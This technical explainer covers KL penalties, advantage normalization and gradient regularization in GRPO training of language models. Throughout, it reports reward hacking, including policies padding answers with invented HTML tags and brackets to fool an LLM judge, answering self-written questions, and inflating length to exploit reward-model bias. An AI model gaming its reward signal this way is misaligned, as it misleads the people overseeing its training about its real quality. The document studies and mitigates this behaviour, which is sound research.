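$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s} - \beta\sum_{j\ge t}\delta_{i,j}$$

They use $k_1$ here because its terms can be positive or negative. A sum of $k_3$ terms could only ever penalize.

### The exchange rate between score and KL

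Placement also determines how much score the policy must gain to justify moving away from the reference. With the penalty in the loss, the effective coefficient in the reward model's own units is $\beta s$, as the tests of removing the division already had to take into account. Vojnovic and Yun make the same point. With the penalty in the reward, before normalization, Yao and colleagues derive a different update for a prompt with a large group:

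$$\frac{1}{\tilde s}\Big(\nabla\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\nabla\text{KL}\Big)$$

where $\tilde s$ is the spread of the penalized scores. The division now rescales the score and the penalty together, so the exchange rate stays at $\beta$.

With the KL penalty in the loss and $\beta = 0.04$, a prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 requires a gain of 0.08 points to offset each additional nat of KL from the reference (a nat is the unit of KL when logarithms are natural). If the standard deviation is 0.1, a gain of 0.004 points is enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would prefer the higher-scoring of two answers 0.004 points apart 50.1% of the time. With the penalty in the reward, the required gain is 0.04 points per nat on both prompts.

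The spread also changes during training. In the earlier group with seven scores of 1.00 and one exploit at 9.00, the spread is 2.83 and the effective coefficient is 0.11. The coefficient rises to 0.17 when half the answers contain the exploit. Once all eight contain it, only small score differences remain, and a spread of 0.1 lowers the coefficient to 0.004. The penalty is therefore strongest while a large exploit is becoming more common and weakens after it has taken over, when the penalty should pull the policy back. For an exploit worth only 0.08 points, the penalty is weak throughout.

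Putting the KL penalty in the reward also ties $\beta$ to the scale of the reward model's scores. If a new reward model gives scores twice as large, the penalty becomes half as strong relative to them, and the developer has to retune $\beta$. With the penalty in the loss, $\beta$ doesn't depend on that scale, because GRPO divides the rewards by their group's standard deviation.

The penalty can also take over the ranking. If all the scores in a group tie and the answers' summed log-ratios are $D_i$, the advantages become

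$$\frac{-\beta(D_i-\bar D)}{\beta\,\text{std}(D)} = -\frac{D_i-\bar D}{\text{std}(D)}$$

and $\beta$ cancels, as the bonus weight did in Wang's household-task agents. Exact ties are rare with a reward model, but something similar happens when the scores are merely close. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 10 nats, then at $\beta = 0.04$ the penalties have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, which swamps a score spread of 0.1. This would stop the policy from chasing meaningless gaps, but it would also hide small real improvements.

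The amount of reward that offsets one unit of KL varies only because GRPO both puts the KL penalty in the loss and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, as in Dr. GRPO or *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the amount is $\beta$ whether the penalty is in the loss or the reward.

### Experiments with answer checkers

Shah and colleagues compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems using RLOO, with five answers per prompt and KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide by the spread of the group's rewards. An answer checker supplied the rewards, so the experiments test the gradients but not whether the penalty protects against a flawed reward model.

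| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Stable, best scores |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Stable, lower scores |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Unstable at some coefficients with Qwen and at all but one with Llama |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |

The theory explains both failures. Using $k_1$ in the loss adds noise that averages to zero, and using $k_3$ in the reward makes rare tokens even less likely.

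The gap between the two stable settings, $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss, is harder to explain. At a KL coefficient of 0.05, $k_1$ in the reward beat $k_3$ in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions with Qwen, and by 16% and 4% with Llama. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also beat $k_3$ in the loss.

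Equal coefficients don't mean equally strong restraint, though. Smaller coefficients gave better scores in both stable settings, and Qwen stayed closer to the reference, as measured by $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, when it trained with $k_3$ in the loss. Part of the gap may therefore come from $k_3$ restricting useful learning more. A correct checker leaves no exploit for a penalty to prevent. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without any penalty did best. The ranking could change with a learned reward model, where a penalty can prevent exploits as well as restrict useful learning.

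The penalty did help when the samples came from outdated versions of the policy. In Dr. GRPO runs on an arithmetic puzzle, where the updates ran 5 to 20 steps ahead of the sampling, both $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss prevented training from becoming unstable.

Yao and colleagues found a very different result when the penalty was in the reward. They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems using standard GRPO, with the division. Subtracting the summed log-ratios from the score before normalization made all three models collapse.

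Their explanation starts from the fact that, with rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximize $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the success rate $p$. A penalty inside the reward is rescaled along with the success rate, so the update no longer follows $2\arcsin\sqrt p - \beta\,\text{KL}$. Their own derivation shows that it still follows $p - \beta\,\text{KL}$ up to a positive factor on each prompt, which differs from GRPO's implicit objective but doesn't obviously lead to collapse. Tied groups, where every response gets the same reward before the penalty, may be a better explanation. An answer checker produces many of them, and in each one the penalty alone would determine the advantages, which the division would scale up to their usual size. A reward model rarely produces exact ties, so the collapse might be milder in chat training.

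Adding the later log-ratios after normalization avoided the collapse but didn't always beat the usual loss term. With this method, the 30-billion-parameter model had a 45% chance of answering a 2025 AIME question correctly at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 22% with the loss term. The 4-billion-parameter model had a 42% chance, compared with 51% with the loss term.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) suggests that the choice between correct and swapped KL gradients matters little near the reference. In its runs with 8-billion-parameter models, the two gradients produced similar curves of reward against KL. A "vanilla" estimate that enforced no penalty had the highest KL for a given reward. The paper speculates that the two gradients could give different results in long runs that move far from the reference.

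Overoptimization occurs in that second regime. When gold reward peaked in Ono and colleagues' summarization run, a Pythia policy assigned the tokens it generated, on average, at least 6.6 times the probability that the reference model did. At that ratio, the true weight is 1.9 and the $k_3$ weight is 0.85.

### Two repairs to the loss term

The training library verl offers a fix that Yao and colleagues describe as a straight-through trick. With $\text{sg}$ for an operation that keeps a number's value but blocks its gradient, the loss term is

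$$k_2 - \text{sg}(k_2) + \text{sg}(k_3)$$

The two $k_2$ values cancel, so the term has the value of $k_3$. Only the first $k_2$ has a gradient, so the weight is $\delta$, which is correct for freshly sampled tokens.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers. On the first update this ratio equals 1, so it might seem to change nothing. But it has a gradient of its own, and that gradient supplies the missing half of the product rule:

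$$\nabla(\rho\,k_3) = \rho\,k_3\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta + \rho\,(1-e^{-\delta})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta = \rho\,\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

The ratio also corrects for tokens that an older policy sampled. Suppose a token had a probability of 20% under both the reference and the sampling policy, and later updates have cut it to 0.2%. Plain $k_3$ gives the token a weight of −99, and verl's version gives −4.6. DeepSeek's version gives −0.046, because the current policy would hardly ever produce the token. DeepSeek made the change mainly for this case. It reports that the unbounded weights of plain $k_3$ cause noisy updates that gradually degrade the samples, and that the correction makes convergence more stable.

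Both repairs also restore the growing penalty on tokens that have become much more likely. They still treat each position separately, so they don't include the KL penalty from later tokens.

### Where GRPO would settle

If a policy could maximize the raw score minus $\beta$ times the exact KL, it would end up at

$$\pi(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Vojnovic and Yun work out the equivalent for GRPO, treating each answer as a single choice and ignoring clipping. Let $P(o)$ be the average normalized advantage of answer $o$ when the rest of its group comes from the same policy. At a resting point, every answer still in use must offer the same marginal return:

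$$P(o) - \beta\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{\pi(o)}\right) = \lambda$$

Multiplying by $\pi(o)$ and summing over the answers makes the penalty terms cancel. That leaves $\lambda$ equal to the average advantage, which is zero because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Therefore

$$\pi(o) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{1-P(o)/\beta}$$

A simple fraction replaces the exponential. No answer the policy still gives can have an average advantage of $\beta$ or more, so at $\beta = 0.04$ probability keeps moving toward the favoured answers until hardly any advantage is left to gain. As answers get worse, the fraction shrinks much more slowly than the exponential. If $P(o)/\beta$ is −9, the fraction multiplies an answer's reference probability by 0.1, whereas the exponential would multiply it by $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001.

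Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and one is an exploit that scores 0.08 higher and has a reference probability of 1%. With $\beta = 0.04$, the exponential formula multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^2$, or 7.4, which raises its probability to about 7%. GRPO raises it to 96% with groups of two and to 99.8% with very large groups. The GRPO figures would be the same for a score gap of 8, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the gap. For very large groups, the favoured answer's probability is at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, however small its reference probability, as long as that isn't zero.

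Real runs stop well before such a resting point, and one network has to serve many prompts, so these percentages indicate the direction in which training pushes the policy rather than a likely outcome. Correcting the KL gradient isn't enough on its own. With the exact KL but the division still in place, groups of two would multiply the exploit's odds by $e^{25}$ and almost eliminate the honest answer. Vojnovic and Yun recover the exponential form only when they both use the exact KL and drop the division. *DeepSeek-V3.2* makes both changes, although it applies its KL correction one token at a time.

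## How large the KL coefficient is and how much it protects

Published KL coefficients for training on learned rewards commonly lie between 0.005 and 0.1, but the same coefficient can constrain two runs very differently. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. This helps if the policy would otherwise have moved past the point where gold reward peaks, but hurts if it would have stopped before that point.

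### Coefficients in use

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used both PPO and GRPO. It says the KL coefficients for the two algorithms aren't directly comparable, because they apply the penalty in different places. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used PPO. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) used Dr. GRPO with the penalty in the loss.

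The last column of the table shows how much the score must rise to offset one more nat of KL at each coefficient, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. These values assume the standard form of each algorithm.

| Work | Algorithm and policy | β | Score per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | GRPO, 7B mathematics model | 0.04 | 0.04 × $s$ |
| *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | GRPO, Pythia 6.9B | 0.1 | 0.1 × $s$ |
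| *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | PPO, Pythia 1B and 2.8B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | PPO, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* | PPO | 0.02 and 0.03 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| Fu and colleagues | PPO, several chat models | 0.005 | 0.005 |
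| Ono and colleagues | Dr. GRPO, Pythia 2.8B | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Ono and colleagues | Dr. GRPO, Pythia 1B and Qwen2.5 3B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ono and colleagues | Dr. GRPO, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Dr. GRPO, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A coefficient of 0.1 therefore trades reward against KL at the same rate in GRPO as in PPO only on prompts where the scores have a standard deviation of 1. Even the values in the last column aren't fully comparable, because one point can mean different things under different reward models. PPO also estimates KL with $k_1$, while standard GRPO uses $k_3$.

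KL adds up over a whole answer, so even these small coefficients can produce a substantial penalty. In Ono and colleagues' summarization run, gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100. With their coefficient of 0.01, the penalty at that KL is 1 point of reward. When two answers differ by 1 point, annotators should prefer the better one 73% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty would be 10 points.

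### Stronger and weaker penalties

Ono and colleagues tried six coefficients, from 0 to 0.2, on their two smaller policies. At 0.001, gold reward collapsed. At 0.01, the value they kept for Pythia 1B, the policy still lost most of its gain after the peak. Larger coefficients held the policy at a lower KL, but Ono and colleagues argue that they also reduced exploration. The value they kept for Qwen2.5 1.5B was ten times larger than for Pythia 1B, so a coefficient that works for one model does not reliably transfer to another.

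Ono and colleagues tested no KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues searched from 0.03 to 0.08 for the same model and task. Their tuned penalty raised Pythia 1B's win rate against the human summaries from 17.8% to 62.2%, whereas Ono and colleagues' run ended at 21.0%. The coefficient may explain only part of the difference, because Ackermann and colleagues trained the reward model on 278,496 preference pairs and Ono and colleagues used 116,000. Ono and colleagues reached 63.3% with five times as many pairs.

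Other sweeps have had mixed results. In Fu and colleagues' PPO runs, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. But *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a higher gold score for PPO on Pythia 1B with a coefficient of 0.03 than with 0.05.

Raychev and colleagues found a much larger benefit from weak regularization in online DPO, where β enters a different loss. Across the five values they tried, the peak gold Elo rating mostly rose as β fell, though 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The peak was 357 at β = 0.1 and 1,122 at β = 0.002, a gap that implies the second policy would win about 99% of comparisons with the first.

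These results are consistent with each other if gold reward rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. A weaker penalty would then help runs that end before the peak and hurt runs that end after it. Telling which case applies requires a gold model or human judges. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, for example, chose its coefficients because gold reward was improving at those values.

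### A penalty compared with early stopping

In their 2022 PPO experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that changing the KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL. A larger coefficient only made the policy settle at a smaller KL, so they likened its effect on gold reward to early stopping. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to hyperparameters.

If this held generally, no KL coefficient could raise the peak gold reward. A well-chosen coefficient could only keep the policy from going past the peak, and a developer could get the same result by saving checkpoints and picking the best one.

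Ackermann and colleagues' AlpacaFarm runs suggest that a KL penalty can help even when training is stopped early. They stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, with or without a penalty, and a tuned penalty still improved the final win rate by 4 to 9 points over no penalty. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because they tried up to five coefficients per model and kept the best, while no penalty is a single setting. But the gain appeared at all three model sizes.

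### When a small KL allows a huge reward

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ as $t$ grows.

To see why, let $q(t)$ be the probability that the reference policy writes an answer scoring above $t$. Suppose the trained policy raises this probability to $p$ and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities of answers alone. The average score rises by roughly $pt$ or more, and the KL is at most $p\log(p/q(t))$. To gain $M$ points, the policy can set $p = M/t$, which costs at most

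$$\frac{M}{t}\,\log\frac{M}{t\,q(t)}$$

With an exponential tail, this cost doesn't vanish, because $\log(1/q(t))$ grows in proportion to $t$. If the tail is heavy, $\log(1/q(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the policy can make the cost arbitrarily small by producing rarer and more extreme answers.

For example, suppose $q(t) = 1/t^2$, so that one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. Such answers score 20,000 on average, so if the policy gives them 0.1% of the time, its average score rises by about 20 points. Its KL is only about 0.01, and at a coefficient of 0.1 the penalty is 0.001 points. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.01 could raise the average by only about 0.14 points. When the extreme scores come from errors, the 20-point gain brings almost no improvement in real quality.

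The theorem describes the best policy for the penalized objective, but training may never reach that policy. A policy is unlikely to learn from an answer it would sample once in 100 million attempts. Kwa and colleagues also tested some reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. The theorem's objective uses raw scores, so it is closer to PPO and Dr. GRPO than to standard GRPO, which divides by the spread of the group's scores and so limits the advantage of any answer, however overrated.

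### Why reasoning runs often drop the penalty

Developers who train on answer checkers often set β to zero, because a checker stays accurate however far the policy moves and a KL penalty mostly slows learning. Ackermann and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 technical reports as examples of leaving the penalty out, and the Kimi K2 report as an example of keeping it.

Their own experiments show how much the case for dropping the KL penalty depends on the checker. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, first with a rule that checked the final answer and then with a language model as the judge. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given the correct answer and rated the correctness of the policy's answer from 1 to 5. They rescaled this rating so that correctness earned at most 2 points, as with the rule, and both versions gave up to 3 more points for formatting. The table shows accuracy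 on test questions, with standard deviations over three seeds for the smaller model.

| Reward | Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% ± 0.3 | 44.2% ± 1.2 |
| Checker | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% ± 3.8 | 24.2% ± 1.7 |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the checker supplied the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made little difference to the larger model's. When the judge supplied the reward, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems unless training included a penalty. Without one, policies learned to fill their answers with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores.

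This judge was a prompted language model, not a reward model trained on preferences, but both can give undeserved high scores to unfamiliar text. Even with the penalty, the smaller model's accuracy was 20 points lower with the judge than with a checker. The team hadn't tuned the coefficient for this task, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

### Resetting the reference policy

If the reference model is fixed, the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from it, making further progress harder. One remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a copy of the current policy. *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative variant did this while also retraining the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues kept the reward model unchanged and usually replaced the reference every 200 steps.

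In theory, a reset only weakens the penalty. If the policy reaches the exact optimum before each reset, round $k$ ends at

$$\pi_k(o) \propto \pi_{k-1}(o)\,e^{r(o)/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o)\,e^{k\,r(o)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for the original reference with a coefficient of $\beta/k$, so five rounds at 0.3 should end where a single long run at 0.06 does. The effective coefficient approaches zero as the number of rounds grows, so resets don't permanently limit how far the policy can drift.

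The experimental results didn't match this prediction. Pythia 1B reached a similar proxy reward with resets at a coefficient of 0.3 and without resets at 0.06, but its gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to $\beta/k$ in round $k$ worked better than a constant coefficient but less well than resets.

On TL;DR, resets raised the win rate against the human summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. The win rate for Qwen2.5 1.5B hardly changed, from 82.5% to 82.0%. Resets require many more gradient steps, because they worked better when each round continued well after the proxy reward had levelled off.

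Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to what happens late in each round. The proxy reward and the size of the policy gradient both jump just after a reset. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the proxy's scores for the policy's current answers match the gold model's more closely. The next round therefore starts with a reward model that is more accurate on those answers, although the model hasn't changed.

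### Steering the policy toward flat optima

This pattern led Ackermann and colleagues to penalize the gradient directly, a method called gradient regularization. In place of a KL penalty, the policy maximizes

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward, $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The argument for this objective runs as follows:

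1. Penalizing the gradient favours flat optima, where small changes to the weights barely change the proxy reward.
2. At a flat optimum, the policy rarely produces two similar answers with very different proxy scores.
3. Similar answers should have similar true quality, so a large gap between their proxy scores must be an error. A policy that rarely produces such pairs avoids these errors.

The third step gives a lower bound on the reward model's error. Suppose two answers within a distance $\delta$ of each other differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. Let $P$ be the probability that two answers from the policy are this close but have proxy scores more than $m$ apart, where $m$ is larger than $L\delta$. Then the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

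$$2\,\big(\sigma(m) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

For example, if the true gap is at most 0.1, annotators should prefer the better answer at most 52.5% of the time, but a proxy gap of more than 2 predicts a rate of over 88%. If a tenth of all pairs have gaps in these ranges, the excess loss is at least 0.025.

The second step assumes that the policy draws answers from a normal distribution with a fixed spread and that the proxy reward varies smoothly. A language model picks discrete tokens, so this part of the proof doesn't apply to it directly. The third step also requires a measure of distance between answers. If distance reflects meaning, adding headings to the same sleep advice barely moves the answer, so a large jump in score counts as an error. Under a measure based on wording, however, the two versions may be far apart, in which case the bound doesn't cover them.

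Although the argument links sharp optima to reward errors, flat optima can still have them. For example, a reward model might steadily overrate longer answers without any abrupt jump in score. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could even cause reward hacking if the proxy has a flat but wrong optimum. A policy that always gives the same exploit would also have a zero gradient, because all the answers in each group would get the same reward.

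Computing the gradient of $\|\nabla J\|^2$ exactly is expensive, so the team estimates it from two ordinary gradients:

1. Compute the gradient $g_1$ of the loss, which is $-J$, at the current weights $\phi$.
2. Move the weights temporarily to $\phi + \varepsilon g_1$, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. This makes the policy slightly worse according to the proxy.
3. Compute the gradient $g_2$ there, using the same answers and scores.
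4. Restore the original weights and update them with

$$g_1 + \gamma\,\frac{g_2 - g_1}{\varepsilon}$$

The fraction approximates half the gradient of $\|\nabla J\|^2$. It is large where the gradient changes quickly, such as near a sharp optimum. The paper's update equation has $\gamma/2$ where its code has $\gamma$, so anyone reproducing the results needs to check which one the reported strengths refer to.

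The second gradient adds little time to each step. In the team's mathematics runs, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, while the policy update took 0.15 seconds with the method and 0.06 seconds without it. Drawing new answers from the shifted policy is more correct in principle, but in single runs it did worse than reusing the old answers at three of the four strengths tested.

The main comparison with a KL penalty used AlpacaFarm. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preference labels and judged the trained policies against reference answers. Each method was tuned and used early stopping.

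| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size, although its lead over the KL penalty was under 2 points for the two smaller models. In three runs of the whole 1.5B pipeline, each with its own starting policy and reward model, it beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Resets came first when the reward model was most accurate, with 42.4% compared with 40.2% for gradient regularization. Resets helped a lot on TL;DR, but on AlpacaFarm they did about as well as a fixed reference on the smaller models and worse on the largest.

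On GSM8K with the language-model judge, the advantage over the KL penalty was much larger. Accuracy reached 41.0% for the 0.5B policy and 67.8% for the 1.5B policy, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% with the untuned penalty. In a run with the judge and no regularization, the gradient grew as the hacking began. A developer can measure the gradient without a gold model, so a sudden rise could serve as a warning, but this would miss an exploit where the gradient stays small.

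All of these runs used Dr. GRPO, whose gradient tends to shrink as the score gaps within a group shrink. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, so a small gradient would be a less reliable sign that similar answers receive similar scores. These experiments don't show whether the method would still beat a KL penalty with standard GRPO.

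## How chat models trained with GRPO come to write longer answers

In some published chat runs, GRPO doubled the length of a model's answers. Much of this growth seems to come from reward models that overrate long answers. GRPO's loss also divides by answer length, which can add to the growth, but the evidence for that comes mainly from mathematics.

### Chat runs that report length

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 400 steps with reasoning mode turned off. They took prompts from a public set of human preference votes on chatbot answers and used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They sampled eight answers per prompt and set the KL coefficient to 0.001. The table shows results on two chat benchmarks, of which only AlpacaEval adjusts its scores for length.

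| Policy | Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 66.6 | 85.8 | 1,139 | 2,374 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 40.1 | 33.9 | 737 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard | 77.2 | 90.6 | 1,171 | 2,343 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 50.2 | 53.5 | 778 | 1,670 |

The 8B model's Arena-Hard answers doubled in average length while the model's score rose by 13.4 points. Length grew throughout training. A run with a length penalty reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the extra tokens were mostly unnecessary for the score.

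After training, the 4B model's Arena-Hard score rose by 19.2 points, but its length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell by 6.2. The benchmarks use different prompts, so the length adjustment may not explain the whole difference.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) reports a more extreme case from T-Tech, where the team was adapting Qwen3-8B to Russian-language corporate requests. When the reward model's score was the only reward, the policy learned to write extra questions and answer them itself. Its proxy reward rose, but the team judged the training ineffective. The KL coefficient was again 0.001, well below most values used in other chat runs. The team later raised it to 0.01 and added a length penalty.

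GRPO can also make answers shorter. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on UltraFeedback prompts with an older Skywork reward model. After 150 steps, the model's AlpacaEval answers were 44% shorter, and its length-controlled win rate had risen from 59.4% to 77.1%. The starting model's answers may already have been wordier than those the reward model scored highest. Later checkpoints had higher proxy rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, so a run can overoptimize even if its answers get shorter at first.

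Training can also lengthen text that the reward model never receives. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a reasoning model, describes chat training in which length increased rapidly, mostly in the reasoning before the answer. The reward model received only the final answer, so a bias toward long text couldn't have rewarded the longer reasoning directly. The report therefore distinguishes this growth from reward hacking, although NVIDIA considered much of the reasoning redundant for chat prompts and added a penalty to shorten it.

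### How a slight taste for length becomes a steady push

Preference data often favour longer answers only slightly, but the scores of a reward model trained on them can correlate strongly with length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgments of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-made preferences). In WebGPT, the longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons, but when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72. The two figures were 59.6% and 0.55 for Stack, and 63.1% and 0.67 for RLCD.

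Singhal and colleagues traced the amplification to the examples that were easy for the reward models to learn. On most pairs, the models barely learned to tell the two answers apart. Their confident predictions were mostly on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, and their confident mistakes were mostly cases where they wrongly picked the longer answer. Balancing the data didn't always help. When the team balanced RLCD so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

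Suppose GRPO samples eight equally good answers to one prompt, with lengths from 300 to 650 tokens in steps of 50. If the reward model adds 0.02 points for every 50 tokens, the scores run from 1.00 to 1.14. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would prefer the longest answer to the shortest only 53.5% of the time.

The mean score is 1.07 and the standard deviation is 0.049. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages that depend only on length, rising in even steps from −1.43 for the shortest answer to +1.43 for the longest.

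The effect on average length is easy to calculate if an update multiplies each answer's probability by $1 + \eta \hat A_i$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. With $L_i$ for the length of answer $i$, the average length changes by

$$\frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat A_i\,(L_i-\bar L) = \eta\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{corr}(r,L)\,s_L$$

where $\text{corr}(r,L)$ is the correlation between score and length within the group and $s_L$ is the standard deviation of the lengths. The number of points that the reward model gives per token doesn't appear. In the example the correlation is 1 and $s_L$ is 122 tokens, so a step with $\eta = 0.01$ adds about 1.1 tokens to the average answer. If the spread of lengths stayed the same, 400 such steps would add about 430 tokens. In Li, Lou and colleagues' 8B run, Arena-Hard answers grew by about 2.9 tokens per step on average.

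Without spread normalization, the right-hand side is also multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores, so the step for this group adds 0.05 tokens instead of 1.1.

Real differences in quality weaken the push toward longer answers. If quality also varied independently of length, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation between score and length would drop to about 0.05, and a normalized update would add about 0.05 tokens. Even so, the bias accumulates across prompts, and its effect grows as the answers in a group become more similar in quality.

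Comparing answers within a group also does not limit their length. As the answers get longer, the group's mean score rises, but the longest answers still score above it. Answers therefore keep growing until the reward model stops scoring longer ones higher, the KL penalty offsets the gain from extra length, or they reach the token limit (4,096 in Li, Lou and colleagues' runs).

In their survey, Wang and colleagues call traits such as verbosity "survivor features" because they survive when a reward model compresses many criteria into one score. Reward models differ in how much they favour verbosity. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on solutions to GSM8K problems, including correct solutions that a language model had rewritten to be at least two to three times longer. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and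 49.5% when it was concise. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, scored 81.2% on concise solutions and 56.2% on verbose ones.

These results on mathematics may not predict what a reward model favours in chat. A Skywork model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama was among the four that did better with concise solutions, but when Li, Lou and colleagues trained a chat model with a reward model from the same family, its answers doubled in length.

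Changing only the reward model can change the length of a policy's answers. Tsymboi and colleagues trained two 32-billion-parameter policies, each with a different reward model. The first reward model was trained on general preferences, and the second also used preferences from their company. On the company's benchmark, the policy trained with the second reward model averaged 362 tokens per answer instead of 286 and scored about 2 points lower. On a public Russian benchmark, the two policies wrote equally long answers. The team suspects that the second reward model had learned superficial stylistic biases from the company's data.

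### How the loss treats a long bad answer

GRPO's loss can affect length even if the reward model has no preference for it. Suppose that two wrong answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, both have an advantage of −1. Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by its length:

| Answer | Advantage | GRPO, weight per token | Dr. GRPO, weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −1 |
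| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −1 |

GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length. If a 100-token answer and a 1,000-token answer are both wrong and have the same negative advantage, each token of the short answer therefore gets ten times the penalty of a token in the long one. This includes the token that ends the answer, so training discourages the policy from stopping after 100 tokens ten times as strongly as from stopping after 1,000. As a result, long wrong answers lose probability more slowly than short ones. Dr. GRPO instead uses the same constant factor for every answer.

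For answers with a positive advantage, the division has the opposite effect. If both answers had an advantage of +1, training would reinforce the end of the short answer ten times as strongly. If score and length are unrelated, the two effects cancel on average, because answers of any given length score above the group's mean as often, and by as much, as they score below it. In that case, the division makes bad answers longer and good ones shorter without changing the overall average length.

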